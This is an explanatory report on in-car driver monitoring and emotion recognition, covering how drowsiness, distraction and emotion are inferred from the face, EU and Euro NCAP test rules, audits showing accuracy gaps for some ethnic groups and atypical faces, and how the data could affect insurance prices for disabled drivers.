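# Emotion recognition and driver monitoring in cars: accuracy claims, privacy, and insurance discrimination against disabled drivers

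## Cameras that watch the driver, and what they are used to infer

A driver monitoring system uses a camera inside the vehicle and software to estimate, from the driver's face, where the driver is looking and whether they are alert. Some products add emotion recognition, which is software that assigns a person an emotion, such as anger, based on their face, voice or body signals. Carmakers fit these systems mainly for safety. If a driver's eyes stay shut for longer than a blink, or point away from the road for too long, the car sounds an alarm and shows a warning. If the driver does not respond, it may also vibrate the seat or pulse the brakes, as Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* explains. *Worried about Flock cameras?* (Poultney, 2026) reported that the European Union has required a driver-facing camera in all new cars since July 2026.

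Estimates of a driver's condition could be used for more than setting off an alarm. Insurers already base some premiums on data about how people brake and accelerate, and they could in principle use data from the cabin camera too. That would matter most to drivers whom the software misreads, who may include disabled drivers whose face or head does not move in the usual way.

### The camera and the software

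Most driver monitoring cameras work in near-infrared light, just beyond the red light people can see. Small lamps in or beside the camera light up the driver's face, so the picture stays usable at night. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) gives the typical wavelengths as 850 to 940 nanometres and describes lamps that flash very briefly in time with the shutter. Camera sensors respond better at 850 nanometres, but the driver can see a faint red glow from the lamps at that wavelength, unlike at 940 nanometres.

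A2MAC1 takes cars apart to study and cost their components. Its engineer Elena Zhelondz gave figures on in-car cameras in a May 2024 interview for *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a white paper from the German applied research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. About 60% of driver monitoring cameras were on the steering column or around the instrument cluster, 25% were on the A-pillar (the post between the windscreen and the front door), and 7% were at the rear-view mirror. At Chinese prices, a camera module cost about $36 on average with infrared lamps and about $27 without. Ordinary colour cameras were the second most common type. They usually sit near the roof, cover the whole cabin, and mostly take photos and videos of the passengers. Only 4% of interior sensors were cameras that measure depth, mainly because these cost more, so most driver monitoring starts from a flat image.

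The software finds the face in each frame and then marks points on it, known as landmarks. Zambrano, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction*, built such a system in Quito from an ordinary USB camera and MediaPipe, a software toolkit that places 468 points on the face. Six of those points surround each eye, two at the corners and four on the lids, and they give the eye aspect ratio:

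EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 × |p1 − p4|)

The ratio is the sum of two distances between the upper and lower lids, divided by twice the distance between the corners of the eye, so it falls as the eye closes. A similar ratio for the mouth rises as the mouth opens. The positions of the irises and the tilt of the head indicate where the driver is looking.

Industrial systems produce similar records. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator study that used an infrared camera behind the steering wheel, taking 60 images a second, and software from the parts supplier AISIN Europe. The system recorded the orientation of the face in degrees, the opening of the eyes in millimetres, and the horizontal and vertical angles of gaze. Labels such as "drowsy", "distracted" and "angry" come only from further processing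 of these measurements.

### Measurements, states and emotions

Suppliers often sell three kinds of output as one product: measurements, such as head angle, gaze direction or eyelid opening; driver states, such as drowsiness or distraction; and emotions, such as anger, happiness or stress.

Measurements need the fewest assumptions. The camera must have a clear view, and the software must put its points in the right places. An engineer can check the result with a second instrument, but it can still be wrong. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) lists poor light, glare, glasses, hats and head movements among the things that defeat cameras. Infrared lamps help in the dark and, according to Zhelondz, make the eyes visible through sunglasses, but they don't help with a low hat brim or a turned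 head.

Inferring a driver's state from a measurement requires a written rule or a trained classifier, and the rule rests on an assumption about people. Such rules can be simple. A recommended Chinese national standard, summarised by Fraunhofer IOSB, counts a driver as yawning when the height of the mouth opening exceeds 0.6 of its width for at least three seconds, and it sets the limit for closed eyes at two seconds. Yawning is an interpretation of the mouth ratio, which also responds to speech and laughter, as Zambrano and colleagues point out. Concluding that the driver is tired requires a second interpretation, this time of the yawn.

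Distraction is even harder to infer from camera images, because a person can look straight at the road while thinking about something else. Halin and colleagues asked 29 people to drive in the simulator, sometimes while answering two-digit additions aloud. On the motorway, drivers looked at the centre of the road 73.3% of the time in the sessions with sums and 76.1% in the sessions without. The difference was small, and it was the opposite of what most earlier studies had found, which was that distracted drivers looked more at the centre of the road. Within the sessions with sums, drivers' gaze was more concentrated while they were calculating and more scattered in the gaps between sums. A rule that equates a steady forward gaze with attention would therefore have rated these drivers as more attentive during the arithmetic than between sums.

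The signs used to infer a driver's state can also have innocent or unrelated causes. Washington (2024), in *Vehicle Safety Systems*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, notes that these systems may treat closed eyes and swerving as signs of intoxication, although sleepiness and certain medical conditions can produce the same signs. My Car Does What's *Direct Driver Monitoring System*, a guide for US motorists, states that the technology estimates where a driver is looking and cannot guarantee that the driver is alert enough to drive safely.

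Labelling a driver's emotion requires everything that measuring head angle does, but the developer must also assume that a feeling shows on the face, that it shows in a similar way on different faces, and that the training examples were labelled correctly. No instrument can measure anger as it can head angle, so the ground truth, the reference answer against which developers score a system, has to come from people's judgements or from instructions to actors. The Quito system used geometry to measure eye closure and head position but needed a separate neural network for emotion. Zambrano and colleagues trained that network on roughly 30,000 labelled pictures of faces.

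Emotion labels can come from conditions far from real driving. *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project with staff of the Chinese carmaker SERES, collected 3,600 short clips of people expressing six emotional categories in a car. A language model drafted the dialogues and assigned the emotions, and human annotators reviewed them. The 25 participants had performance training and spoke their lines in parked cars. The team re-recorded any clip in which the expression did not match the intended emotion. Three experts then labelled each clip and agreed closely, with a kappa coefficient (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87. This agreement shows that the performances were easy to recognise, but it does not measure how well anyone can recognise what a driver feels in traffic. The clips of tired and distracted drivers were also performed, so a label such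 as "fatigue" can rest on acting.

In practice, the three kinds of output overlap. Halin and colleagues list emotions as one of five driver states, alongside drowsiness, mental workload, distraction and being under the influence. McStay and Urquhart (2022), in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, group stress with fatigue and intoxication, and treat anger and joy separately as expressions of emotion. Some designs also feed one output into another. Zambrano and colleagues want the emotion label to help distinguish eyes that narrow in a smile from eyes that close in fatigue. This could reduce false alarms for many drivers, but a wrong guess about emotion can also cause a false drowsiness warning.

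### Who makes the systems and who buys them

A few specialist companies supply much of the software. Smart Eye, a Swedish firm, advertises gaze tracking, drowsiness detection, detection of alcohol and drug impairment, driver identification and the reading of "mood, emotions and reactions" on a single product page, *Driver Monitoring System (DMS)*. The emotion software comes from Affectiva, which Smart Eye bought in 2021. Smart Eye says that more than 6 million cars on the road have its driver monitoring system and that 24 carmakers are customers, but it does not say how many cars run the emotion feature. Its Australian competitor Seeing Machines reported 10,179,189 cars on the road with its technology in November 2026, nearly 2 million more than a quarter earlier.

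These firms are part of an ordinary automotive supply chain. Chipmakers such as Infineon provide the electronics, large parts suppliers such as ZF assemble whole systems, and the carmaker decides what to install and what to do with the results. Carmakers buy the systems for several reasons, including safety rules and crash-test ratings. In the United States, according to S&P Global, the systems have mainly been used to check that drivers stay engaged while using hands-free features such as Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise.

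Some in the industry also see comfort and commercial uses for monitoring occupants. In 2023, Marco Willems of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, set out a vision, rather than a feature of cars on sale, for a "digital twin" of every person in the cabin. This continuously updated record might include height, weight, mood, workload, drowsiness and heart rate. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's account of his talk, he called occupant monitoring "a huge data source for digital business models in the future". Seth Grimes, one of 13 experts whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed in 2020, doubted the demand and dismissed emotion sensing in cars as "a solution that is trying to discover a market".

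Trucks are a different market because the buyer is usually an employer. Quirin Anker, an engineer at Daimler Truck, told Fraunhofer IOSB that his customers are mainly fleet owners who want effective monitoring at low cost, while drivers want accurate systems that do not annoy them. He suggested that sharing warnings with fleet owners could reveal bad shift schedules and improve working conditions. He named video recording for liability cases, theft protection and training as additional functions. The same record of warnings could also support a complaint against a driver.

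Fleets can also fit existing vehicles with a dashcam that has a driver-facing lens. Only some dashcams connect to the software a company uses to manage its vehicles. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes a dashcam from the Californian firm Speedir that plugs into a USB socket, sounds its own alarms and needs no internet connection. So it is hard to tell from the lens alone who receives the results. In a private car the warning normally goes to the driver, who often owns the vehicle, but in a fleet vehicle with a connected camera it may also go to a manager.

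Even when the analysis runs inside the car, as Smart Eye says its software does, the car could send out a short message such as "drowsy, 14:32" without any video.

### Telematics and the price of insurance

Insurers' monitoring of drivers developed separately from cabin cameras. It uses telematics, the collection of driving data by a car, a phone or a plug-in device. *Telematics for Usage Based Insurance* (Raether, 2025) defines the data as information that identifies driving behaviour, such as speed, hard braking, hard acceleration and trip time. Usage-based insurance is car insurance priced partly on such data. The first American programmes appeared in the late 1990s and offered discounts linked to mileage, according to *Telematics*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. *Monitored driving can knock thousands off motor insurance costs* (The Irish Times,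 2026) presents these policies as particularly useful for young and first-time drivers in Ireland, who often face very high premiums.

An insurer multiplies a base premium by rating factors, which are numbers based on characteristics such as age, type of vehicle and previous claims. Usage-based insurance adds a factor for driving behaviour. The insurer, or a company that supplies it with data, may first summarise this behaviour as a single number, called a driving score. If the base premium is $1,000, a factor of 0.9 for a good score gives a premium of $900, and a factor of 1.15 for a poor score gives $1,150. Advertisements emphasise the discounts, but NAIC's *Want Your Auto Insurer to Track Your Driving?* (2021) warns consumers that premiums can also rise.

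### From a face to a premium

The two technologies could be connected in six steps: an image, an inference from it, a sales claim about the inference, a transfer of data, a driving score and a premium. Ruth, an imaginary driver, has partial facial paralysis. Her left brow sags and narrows her eye, and the left corner of her mouth does not rise when she smiles. She sees well, is wide awake and drives safely.

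The camera in Ruth's new car records her face correctly. Suppose that her right eye measures 30 pixels across with lid gaps of 9 pixels, which gives an eye aspect ratio of 0.30, and that her left eye has the same width but gaps of only 5 pixels, which gives 0.17. The Quito system averages both eyes, which gives Ruth about 0.23. If the software treats anything below 0.25 as closed, it counts her eyes as closed in nearly every frame. PERCLOS, a common measure of drowsiness, is the share of a time window in which the eyelids are at least about 80% closed. Neither of Ruth's eyes is close to 80% closed, but Yang and colleagues compute PERCLOS as the share of frames in which the eye aspect ratio falls below a threshold, so their method would classify her as drowsy. An emotion classifier might also mislabel her half-smile as sadness.

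Thresholds calibrated to each driver could spare Ruth this. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that these would be an improvement, but used fixed thresholds for speed and consistency. Ruth cannot tell which kind her car uses. The brochure advertises accurate drowsiness detection but does not mention whether anyone with a face like hers took part in the tests.

Now suppose the car stores each warning and sends it to the manufacturer, which passes it to a data broker, a company that collects personal data from other firms and sells it. The broker's driving score for Ruth drops, and her insurer applies the factor of 1.15. She pays $150 more a year, and her bill doesn't show that the increase came from monitoring her face.

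The evidence for these links is uneven. Engineers have published the formulas and thresholds that would produce Ruth's false alarm, and suppliers advertise their products. The last links, from a camera's inference to a driving score and from that score to a premium, are the least documented. Insurers price on mileage, speed and hard braking, but NAIC's list of data for usage-based insurance includes no images or facial measurements, though the list is not presented as complete. Washington writes only that data from driver monitoring "could" help to price insurance.

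## How attention and drowsiness are measured, and how accurately

The system in Ruth's car uses a few lines of arithmetic, some thresholds and a timer to decide from the image of her face whether to show a warning on her dashboard. The formulas are public, and EU regulations set how long a driver may look down before the car must respond. Developers set different thresholds and differ in what they accept as the correct answer when they test the result.

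### From eyelid gaps to a drowsiness figure

The eye aspect ratio of Ruth's open right eye was 0.30. Because the ratio shrinks gradually as the lids come down, the software needs a threshold below which it counts the eye as closed. Dewi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection*, took thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 from earlier work. The PERCLOS criterion is that the lids are at least 80% closed, which for Ruth's eye means a ratio of 0.06 or less. At 0.2 her lids have come down by only a third, and with a threshold of 0.3 the software would count her eye as closed while it is fully open. A high threshold is a poor substitute for the 80% criterion, but it is reasonable for counting blinks, because a blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds and a camera taking 30 pictures a second catches it in only 3 to 12.

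The original definition of PERCLOS used a one-minute window, according to *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network*. At 30 frames a second, a minute holds 1,800 frames. If a driver blinks 15 times in that minute, for six frames each, the eyes are closed for 90 frames. If they also close three times for a second and a half each, that adds 135 frames, and PERCLOS is 225 / 1,800, or 12.5%. Some developers leave out ordinary blinks because these have little to do with sleepiness, which lowers the figure to 135 / 1,800, or 7.5%. An alarm set at 10% would therefore go off only if ordinary blinks were counted.

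Differences of this kind are common in the research. The review *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) found that some studies counted an eye as closed at 70% or 75% instead of 80%. Studies that excluded fast blinks used cutoffs of 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. Cameras recorded between 2 and 120 frames a second, and several instruments measuring PERCLOS at the same time could give different values. A PERCLOS of 12% is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states how it was calculated.

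Dewi and colleagues also tested their thresholds on a 61-second clip (1,829 frames) from a dashboard camera in Taiwan. They collected it because few datasets show drivers with small eyes and glasses. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Closed frames | Share of all frames | Blinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 58 | 3.2% | 14 |
| Threshold 0.20 | 77 | 4.2% | 7 |
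| Threshold 0.2103, fitted to the clip | 56 | 3.1% | 6 |
| Threshold 0.30 | 888 | 48.6% | 93 |

With a threshold of 0.30, a driver whose eyes were fully closed for 3% of the minute appears to have had them closed for almost half of it. A threshold of 0.20 looks much better, but the 93% frame accuracy that Dewi and colleagues report for it is lower than the 97% a program would score by calling every frame open. An accuracy of 93% implies 133 wrong frames. The labels and the software each mark a set of frames as closed, one of 77 frames and the other of 58, and these sets can produce 133 errors only if they share a single frame. A small shift in time between the labels and the software's output could explain this, and it would hardly affect an average over a minute. A plausible PERCLOS therefore does not show that the software found the moments when the eyes were shut.

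One remedy is to fit the threshold to each person. Dewi and colleagues set it midway between the ratios for the eye at its most open and most closed, which gave 0.2103 for the driving clip and 0.2923 for one of their other videos. *An Integrated Framework for Multi-State Driver Monitoring* also describes thresholds calibrated to each subject. Calibration helps with small or narrow eyes, but it needs a sample of the driver's normal state, and if the driver sets off already tired, the baseline will reflect that tiredness.

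### Gaze zones and the timer

To detect distraction, the software works out which part of the cabin the driver is looking at. The EU's distraction rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, defines these parts by angles. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), the line of sight starts from a standard eye point 635 millimetres above a reference point in the driver's seat. The zone that matters, Area 3, lies below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downward from the eye point. By default it excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. It includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and, in many cars, much of the central screen.

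A timer runs while the driver's gaze stays in Area 3. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds, in which it travels at least 49 metres. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The carmaker may add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit in difficult conditions that it has declared in its documents. A brief glance out of Area 3 and back must not restart the timer. The carmaker decides how long such a glance may last, but must allow at least 50 milliseconds.

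Suppose the driver in the example is travelling at 60 km/h and reads a message on the central screen for four seconds, looking 35 degrees below the eye point. The timer reaches 3.5 seconds after 105 frames, and the warning sounds half a second before the driver looks up. If the software places the gaze six degrees too high, it records 29 degrees, which is outside the zone, and no warning sounds. The opposite error can cause a warning when the driver is looking just above the boundary.

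The rule covers only single long looks, but a driver can also be badly distracted by repeated shorter ones. Someone who reads a screen for three seconds, looks up for one second and starts again spends three quarters of the time looking down, yet never reaches 3.5 seconds unless the carmaker has set an unusually long tolerance for looks up. An earlier review for the European Commission found a published threshold for this behaviour, which was more than two seconds with the eyes off the road in any six-second period. The final rule lets carmakers choose whether to add such warnings.

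Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, goes further than the EU rules. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points to cars that detect glances away from the road adding up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The driver in the last example would reach that total after 13 seconds. The protocol also awards points for detecting a phone held up in view of the windscreen, which the EU zones exempt. It tests "owl" movements, in which the head turns, separately from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes do, because software that relies on head angle misses eye-only movements. Neither set of rules covers a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else.

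### What counts as the right answer

Every candidate for the ground truth on drowsiness has problems. Abe writes, "There is currently no single method that can adequately measure sleepiness."

The EU's drowsiness rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), relies mainly on test drivers rating their own sleepiness. They use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". They give a rating about every five minutes, and each rating stands for the preceding five minutes, although a person can nod off and recover in much less time. Having to answer may rouse a sleepy driver. Drivers must also judge their own state just as their judgement is getting worse. To allow for some of this, the regulation requires the carmaker to exclude a run if a driver who receives no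 warning reports 7, then 8, then 6, because the ratings are probably unreliable.

Observers can rate the driver instead. The regulation accepts ratings from at least three sleep experts who watch a video of the driver and do not confer until they have finished. Each expert must first score at least 0.70 on a training video with known ratings. Observers do not interrupt the drive, but they judge by the face, as the software does. If a driver's eyelids droop for a reason other than drowsiness, the experts and the software can make the same mistake, and the test will count it as agreement.

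Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it doesn't rely on the face. It is awkward to use in a moving car and not obviously more accurate than face-based measures. In a 1998 experiment that Abe describes, ten adults stayed awake for 42 hours and repeatedly took a reaction-time test. PERCLOS matched their lapses on the test better than the EEG measures did. The regulation lets carmakers use EEG instead of self-ratings if they show that their threshold is equivalent to the right level on the Karolinska scale.

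It accepts PERCLOS on the same terms, which makes the test circular for any system that uses a camera to help detect drowsiness. Software that measures eyelid closure will agree well with a reference that also measures eyelid closure, whether or not the driver was sleepy.

Distraction seems easier to test than drowsiness, because an examiner can tell a driver to look at the glove box and see whether the car reacts. If the driver complies, the glance is correctly labelled as distraction. But instructed glances are long, steady and deliberate, unlike the frequent, brief glances of a normal journey. The test therefore measures whether the system misses a long glance, but provides almost no evidence of how often it wrongly alerts an attentive driver.

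### What the EU tests require

The approval authority or its technical service spot-checks distraction warnings. At least one test driver sits in the car or a simulation of it, without glasses, hat, mask or facial hair unless the carmaker chooses to allow them. The driver looks at up to 14 kinds of place, including each knee, the passenger's footwell, the air vents and the infotainment display, once at low speed and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The car must warn the driver within 4 seconds at the higher speed and 6.5 seconds at the lower, including half a second for measurement uncertainty. If it misses a glance, the examiners may repeat that glance twice. One detection in three attempts is enough, but the system fails if the car misses all three for any one place.

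The European Commission's regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms but requires the system to "minimise" them. During testing, the system must rate the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds before each glance, so a car that sounded constantly could not complete the test. Carmakers must also submit evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, including who took part, and show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. The regulation sets neither the number of participants needed nor an acceptable error rate. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a text based on the EU regulation in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

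The drowsiness rule does contain a pass mark, and it is low. The car must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. The carmaker tests at least ten people and calculates each person's sensitivity, which is the share of drowsy episodes that the system detected:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

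The average across participants must exceed 40%, or 35% if the test is on an open road. Alternatively, the carmaker can show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. If ten people in a simulator each become drowsy once, five warnings are enough to pass. The European Commission says it took account of "the relative immaturity of existing technologies" and wanted requirements that carmakers could meet.

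A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or just after it was 7 or higher. A warning to a driver who was wide awake is a false positive. The regulation defines that term but does not use it in any pass mark. On these figures alone, a system that sounded every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would have a sensitivity of 100%. The only provision against such a system is a general duty to "avoid or minimise" errors.

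The drowsiness rule does not require a camera either. It requires the system to analyse how the car is driven, for example through steering corrections or lane position, and makes measurements of the driver's body optional. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, notes that many cars have long detected fatigue mainly from steering, often together with journey time and time of day. A car's approval under this rule therefore does not show that its cabin camera can detect drowsiness from the driver's face.

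Euro NCAP has stricter requirements for the camera. To earn any points for driver monitoring, a system must work for ages 16 to 80, both sexes, all six Fitzpatrick skin types and eyelid openings of 6 to 12 millimetres. A drooping lid that opens less than 6 millimetres is outside the tested range. The system must also work when the driver has clear glasses, a beard or a face mask, but if a hat or dark sunglasses stop it working, it only has to tell the driver. Euro NCAP counts an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. Carmakers must describe how laughing, singing, eating or rubbing an eye affects the system, but they do not have to show that it works while the driver does these things. The carmaker supplies the evidence in a dossier and a laboratory spot-checks part of it, so the points a car receives do not give the system's error rate.

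### What researchers found when they tested the software

Studies on roads and test tracks suggest that eyelid closure rises with sleepiness, though not in everyone. Abe reports a closed-track experiment using Seeing Machines' driver monitoring system, in which people drove for two hours after 29 hours awake and again after a night's sleep. PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure, rose with sleep loss in 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but did not change in 17 drivers aged 50 to 65. Either the measure missed the older drivers' drowsiness or they withstood the lost sleep better. A study of 89 drivers on a real motorway, using Smart Eye's equipment, found higher PERCLOS at night than by day. A track study of 16 night-shift workers, using a different device, found no difference in PERCLOS between driving after a shift and driving after sleep. All three studies compare averages between conditions, which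 is much easier than deciding whether one driver is drowsy at a given moment.

Software developers often report much better figures. *A Semi-Supervised Neural Framework for Real-Time Drowsiness Detection Using Facial Cues* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.99%, 99.34% and 95.94% on three public collections of drowsiness videos. Earlier work with two of those collections is a reason to treat these results with caution.

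Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, trained neural networks on three public datasets, including the one behind the 99.99% figure. On images held back from the same datasets, the networks were right 85.3% to 98.7% of the time. The researchers then tested them on 30,348 images of South African faces, with skin tones from dark to light. The networks from two of the datasets were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two possible answers. Those two datasets were small. One had 14 participants, and the other had 18 people pretending to drive in its training set. The held-back images probably showed people who also appeared in the training images, so the high scores may partly reflect recognition of particular faces.

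The drop to 50% was a failure on the whole test set, including light-skinned faces, although people often cite this study as evidence about skin tone. The evidence on skin tone comes from the third dataset, which contains photographs of about 2,400 people with open or closed eyes. Networks trained on it did well on the South African images overall and made their errors mostly on certain dark-skinned people. For some of those faces, the parts of the picture that most influenced the network were not facial features.

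Grzelak and Brandao (2021), in *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, audited a published model that estimates drowsiness from blinks. The videos came from sixty people who had filmed themselves in three states, which they described as alert, low vigilant and drowsy. The original developers had trained their model several times and reported the versions that did best on the test videos. When Grzelak and Brandao repeated this, the model classified 67.2% of videos correctly. When they chose the versions without looking at the test videos, accuracy fell to 59.4%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common states. The 95.94% reported in 2026 is for the same collection of videos. A newer method may explain part of the difference, but the audit shows how much reported accuracy can also depend on how researchers run the test.

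The model's accuracy varied by ethnic group. It classified 66.7% of videos correctly for participants labelled Caucasian, 56.7% for those labelled Indo-Aryan and Dravidian, and 50.0% for those labelled Middle Eastern. It also overpredicted drowsiness in some groups. When Middle Eastern participants said they were in the middle state, it classified them as drowsy 88% of the time, compared with 20% for Caucasian participants. These percentages come from very few people. There were eight Middle Eastern participants, so 88% is seven videos out of eight, and four more correct classifications would have brought their overall accuracy level with that of Caucasian participants. Grzelak and Brandao note that groups may differ in how they rate their own drowsiness, which would mean that part of the gap comes from the self-ratings used as ground truth. The dataset had no group of Black participants,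 so it could not be used to test the 2019 finding.

A larger comparison, ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, appeared in November 2026 from an EU-funded project on ethical AI. It describes tests of six models, five publicly available and one built by the researchers, on about 2,000 images from three driving datasets. Half the images showed alert drivers and half showed drowsy ones, and the researchers ran each model on both the full picture and the face alone. In all 12 combinations of model and image type, F1 scores for the best- and worst-served ethnic groups were 27 to 42 points apart. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference its overall score did not show.

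In 9 of the 12 combinations the models did better on bearded drivers, which is harder to explain because a beard does not make tiredness easier to see. The researchers suspect that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training pictures. Grzelak and Brandao had found the opposite in their videos. Beards seemed to interfere with detecting blinks, and their model did worse on men than on women. The direction of a bias can therefore change with the model and the data, so a buyer cannot predict it from a driver's appearance.

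The evidence for large gaps between ethnic groups in how well research models perform is therefore stronger than it was in 2019, and it no longer depends on one test set. It does not directly show how systems in cars on the road perform. ALFIE used still images, whereas a car can track an eyelid over time, and it grouped people by the ethnicity annotators perceived, not by measured skin tone. Production systems also use infrared light and private training data. Carmakers seeking Euro NCAP points now have to demonstrate that their systems work across skin types, and published error rates for each type would settle much of the question.

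None of these audits measured whether better detection reduces crashes, and the EU tests end when the warning sounds. The European Commission attributes 10 to 25% of crashes in the EU to fatigue, which limits the possible benefit. If a system at the legal minimum caught 40% of the drowsy drivers who would otherwise crash, and all of them stopped in time, it would prevent 4 to 10% of all crashes. The real figure would be lower, because drivers ignore warnings, switch them off or hear them too late. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the crash records of similar cars and drivers with and without the warnings.

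### How often an alert is right

Even an accurate system can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because most drivers are awake most of the time. Take 1,000 stretches of driving, of which 10 are drowsy. Suppose that the system has a sensitivity of 90%, far above the EU minimum, and a false alarm rate of 2%. It detects 9 of the 10 drowsy stretches. It also sounds in 2% of the 990 others, which is about 20. Of roughly 29 alerts, 9 are correct:

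0.90 × 10 / (0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 990) = 9 / 28.8 ≈ 31%

If each stretch lasts five minutes, as in the EU test, the example covers 83 hours of driving, with a false alarm about every four hours. Many drivers would accept that to get the nine real warnings, since a needless chime is a minor annoyance. The false alarms are a bigger problem if someone later reads the alerts as a record of the driver's behaviour, because 69% of the entries are wrong.

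The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common drowsiness is. Among lorry drivers at night, drowsiness might affect 100 stretches in 1,000, and then 83% of alerts would be correct. In the original example, detecting every drowsy stretch would raise the share only from 31% to 34%. The false alarm rate matters much more, but neither EU rule limits it. If the software misreads a particular driver's face and raises that driver's false alarm rate from 2% to 4%, only about 19% of the alerts are correct.

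## How emotion is inferred from a driver's face, and whether it works

Emotion recognition uses the same images of the driver's face as drowsiness detection. The software first detects which parts of the face have moved, then infers what the driver is feeling. It detects movement fairly well in good conditions, but psychologists still disagree about whether a facial movement reveals a particular feeling.

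### From facial movements to an emotion label

The standard vocabulary for facial movement is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 is lowering the brows, 12 is pulling the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and 45 is blinking. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) stress that these codes describe movement without assuming that it expresses emotion.

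Human coders need weeks of training, so software now does much of the work. On well-lit photographs of posed faces seen from the front, it agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time. It does worse on everyday pictures, where accuracy was below 83% and the F1 score below 65 out of 100 in a 2017 challenge involving 38 algorithms.

Most developers use basic emotion theory, which is associated with Ekman, to infer feelings from facial movements. It holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere share. For example, raised cheeks with lifted lip corners would mean happiness, and a scowl would mean anger.

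Many newer classifiers skip the action units and learn to predict an emotion directly from an image. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) used a network of this kind. A separate program found the face in each video frame and cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels. The network then scored each frame for "neutral" and each of the six emotions, such as 0.90 for neutral and 0.06 for happy.

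Its developers had tested it on nearly 30,000 internet photographs that 40 people had labelled by emotion. A version trained on a different collection gave the expected label for 75.6% of the photographs, which is a good result for unfamiliar pictures. Van Elburg and colleagues also tried a second network with excellent published scores. It labelled every face in their webcam footage as neutral, even when the researchers pulled very expressive faces.

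Some systems rate emotion on scales instead of sorting it into categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, also called activation, runs from calm to excited. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so these scales are less specific than categories, but a developer who uses them also claims less about what the driver feels.

Emotion recognition systems can also use a driver's voice, behaviour and bodily signals. Cars already have microphones for voice commands, so analysing the voice might need no new hardware, according to *Audiovisual Affect Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karas, Schuller and Schuller, 2024), a survey supported by BMW. A 2018 concept car from Kia combined a camera with heart sensors, and a Toyota concept used face, voice and behaviour. Researchers also measure skin conductance (which rises with sweating), usually through electrodes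 on the fingers.

The cabin camera in BMW's iX, a production car, can take a group photo when the passengers smile. The feature needs no theory of emotion because it works whether or not they are happy.

### What a high test score measures

The 40 people who labelled the internet photographs couldn't ask the people in them how they felt, so they could only label how each face looked. A classifier that reproduces their labels matches an onlooker's judgement of a face, and Barrett and colleagues warn that researchers often call this kind of agreement "accuracy".

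*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) describes two studies in which a model that handles images and text described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers in one study, but 0.693 to people's own reports in the other. Memory may explain part of the gap, because participants reported their feelings only after the task had ended.

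The same problem affects the voice. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech. They then tested them on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

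A and B are the two sets of ratings. The result is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

| What the model used and predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Voice, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Words, arousal | 0.11 | 0.08 |
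| Words, valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

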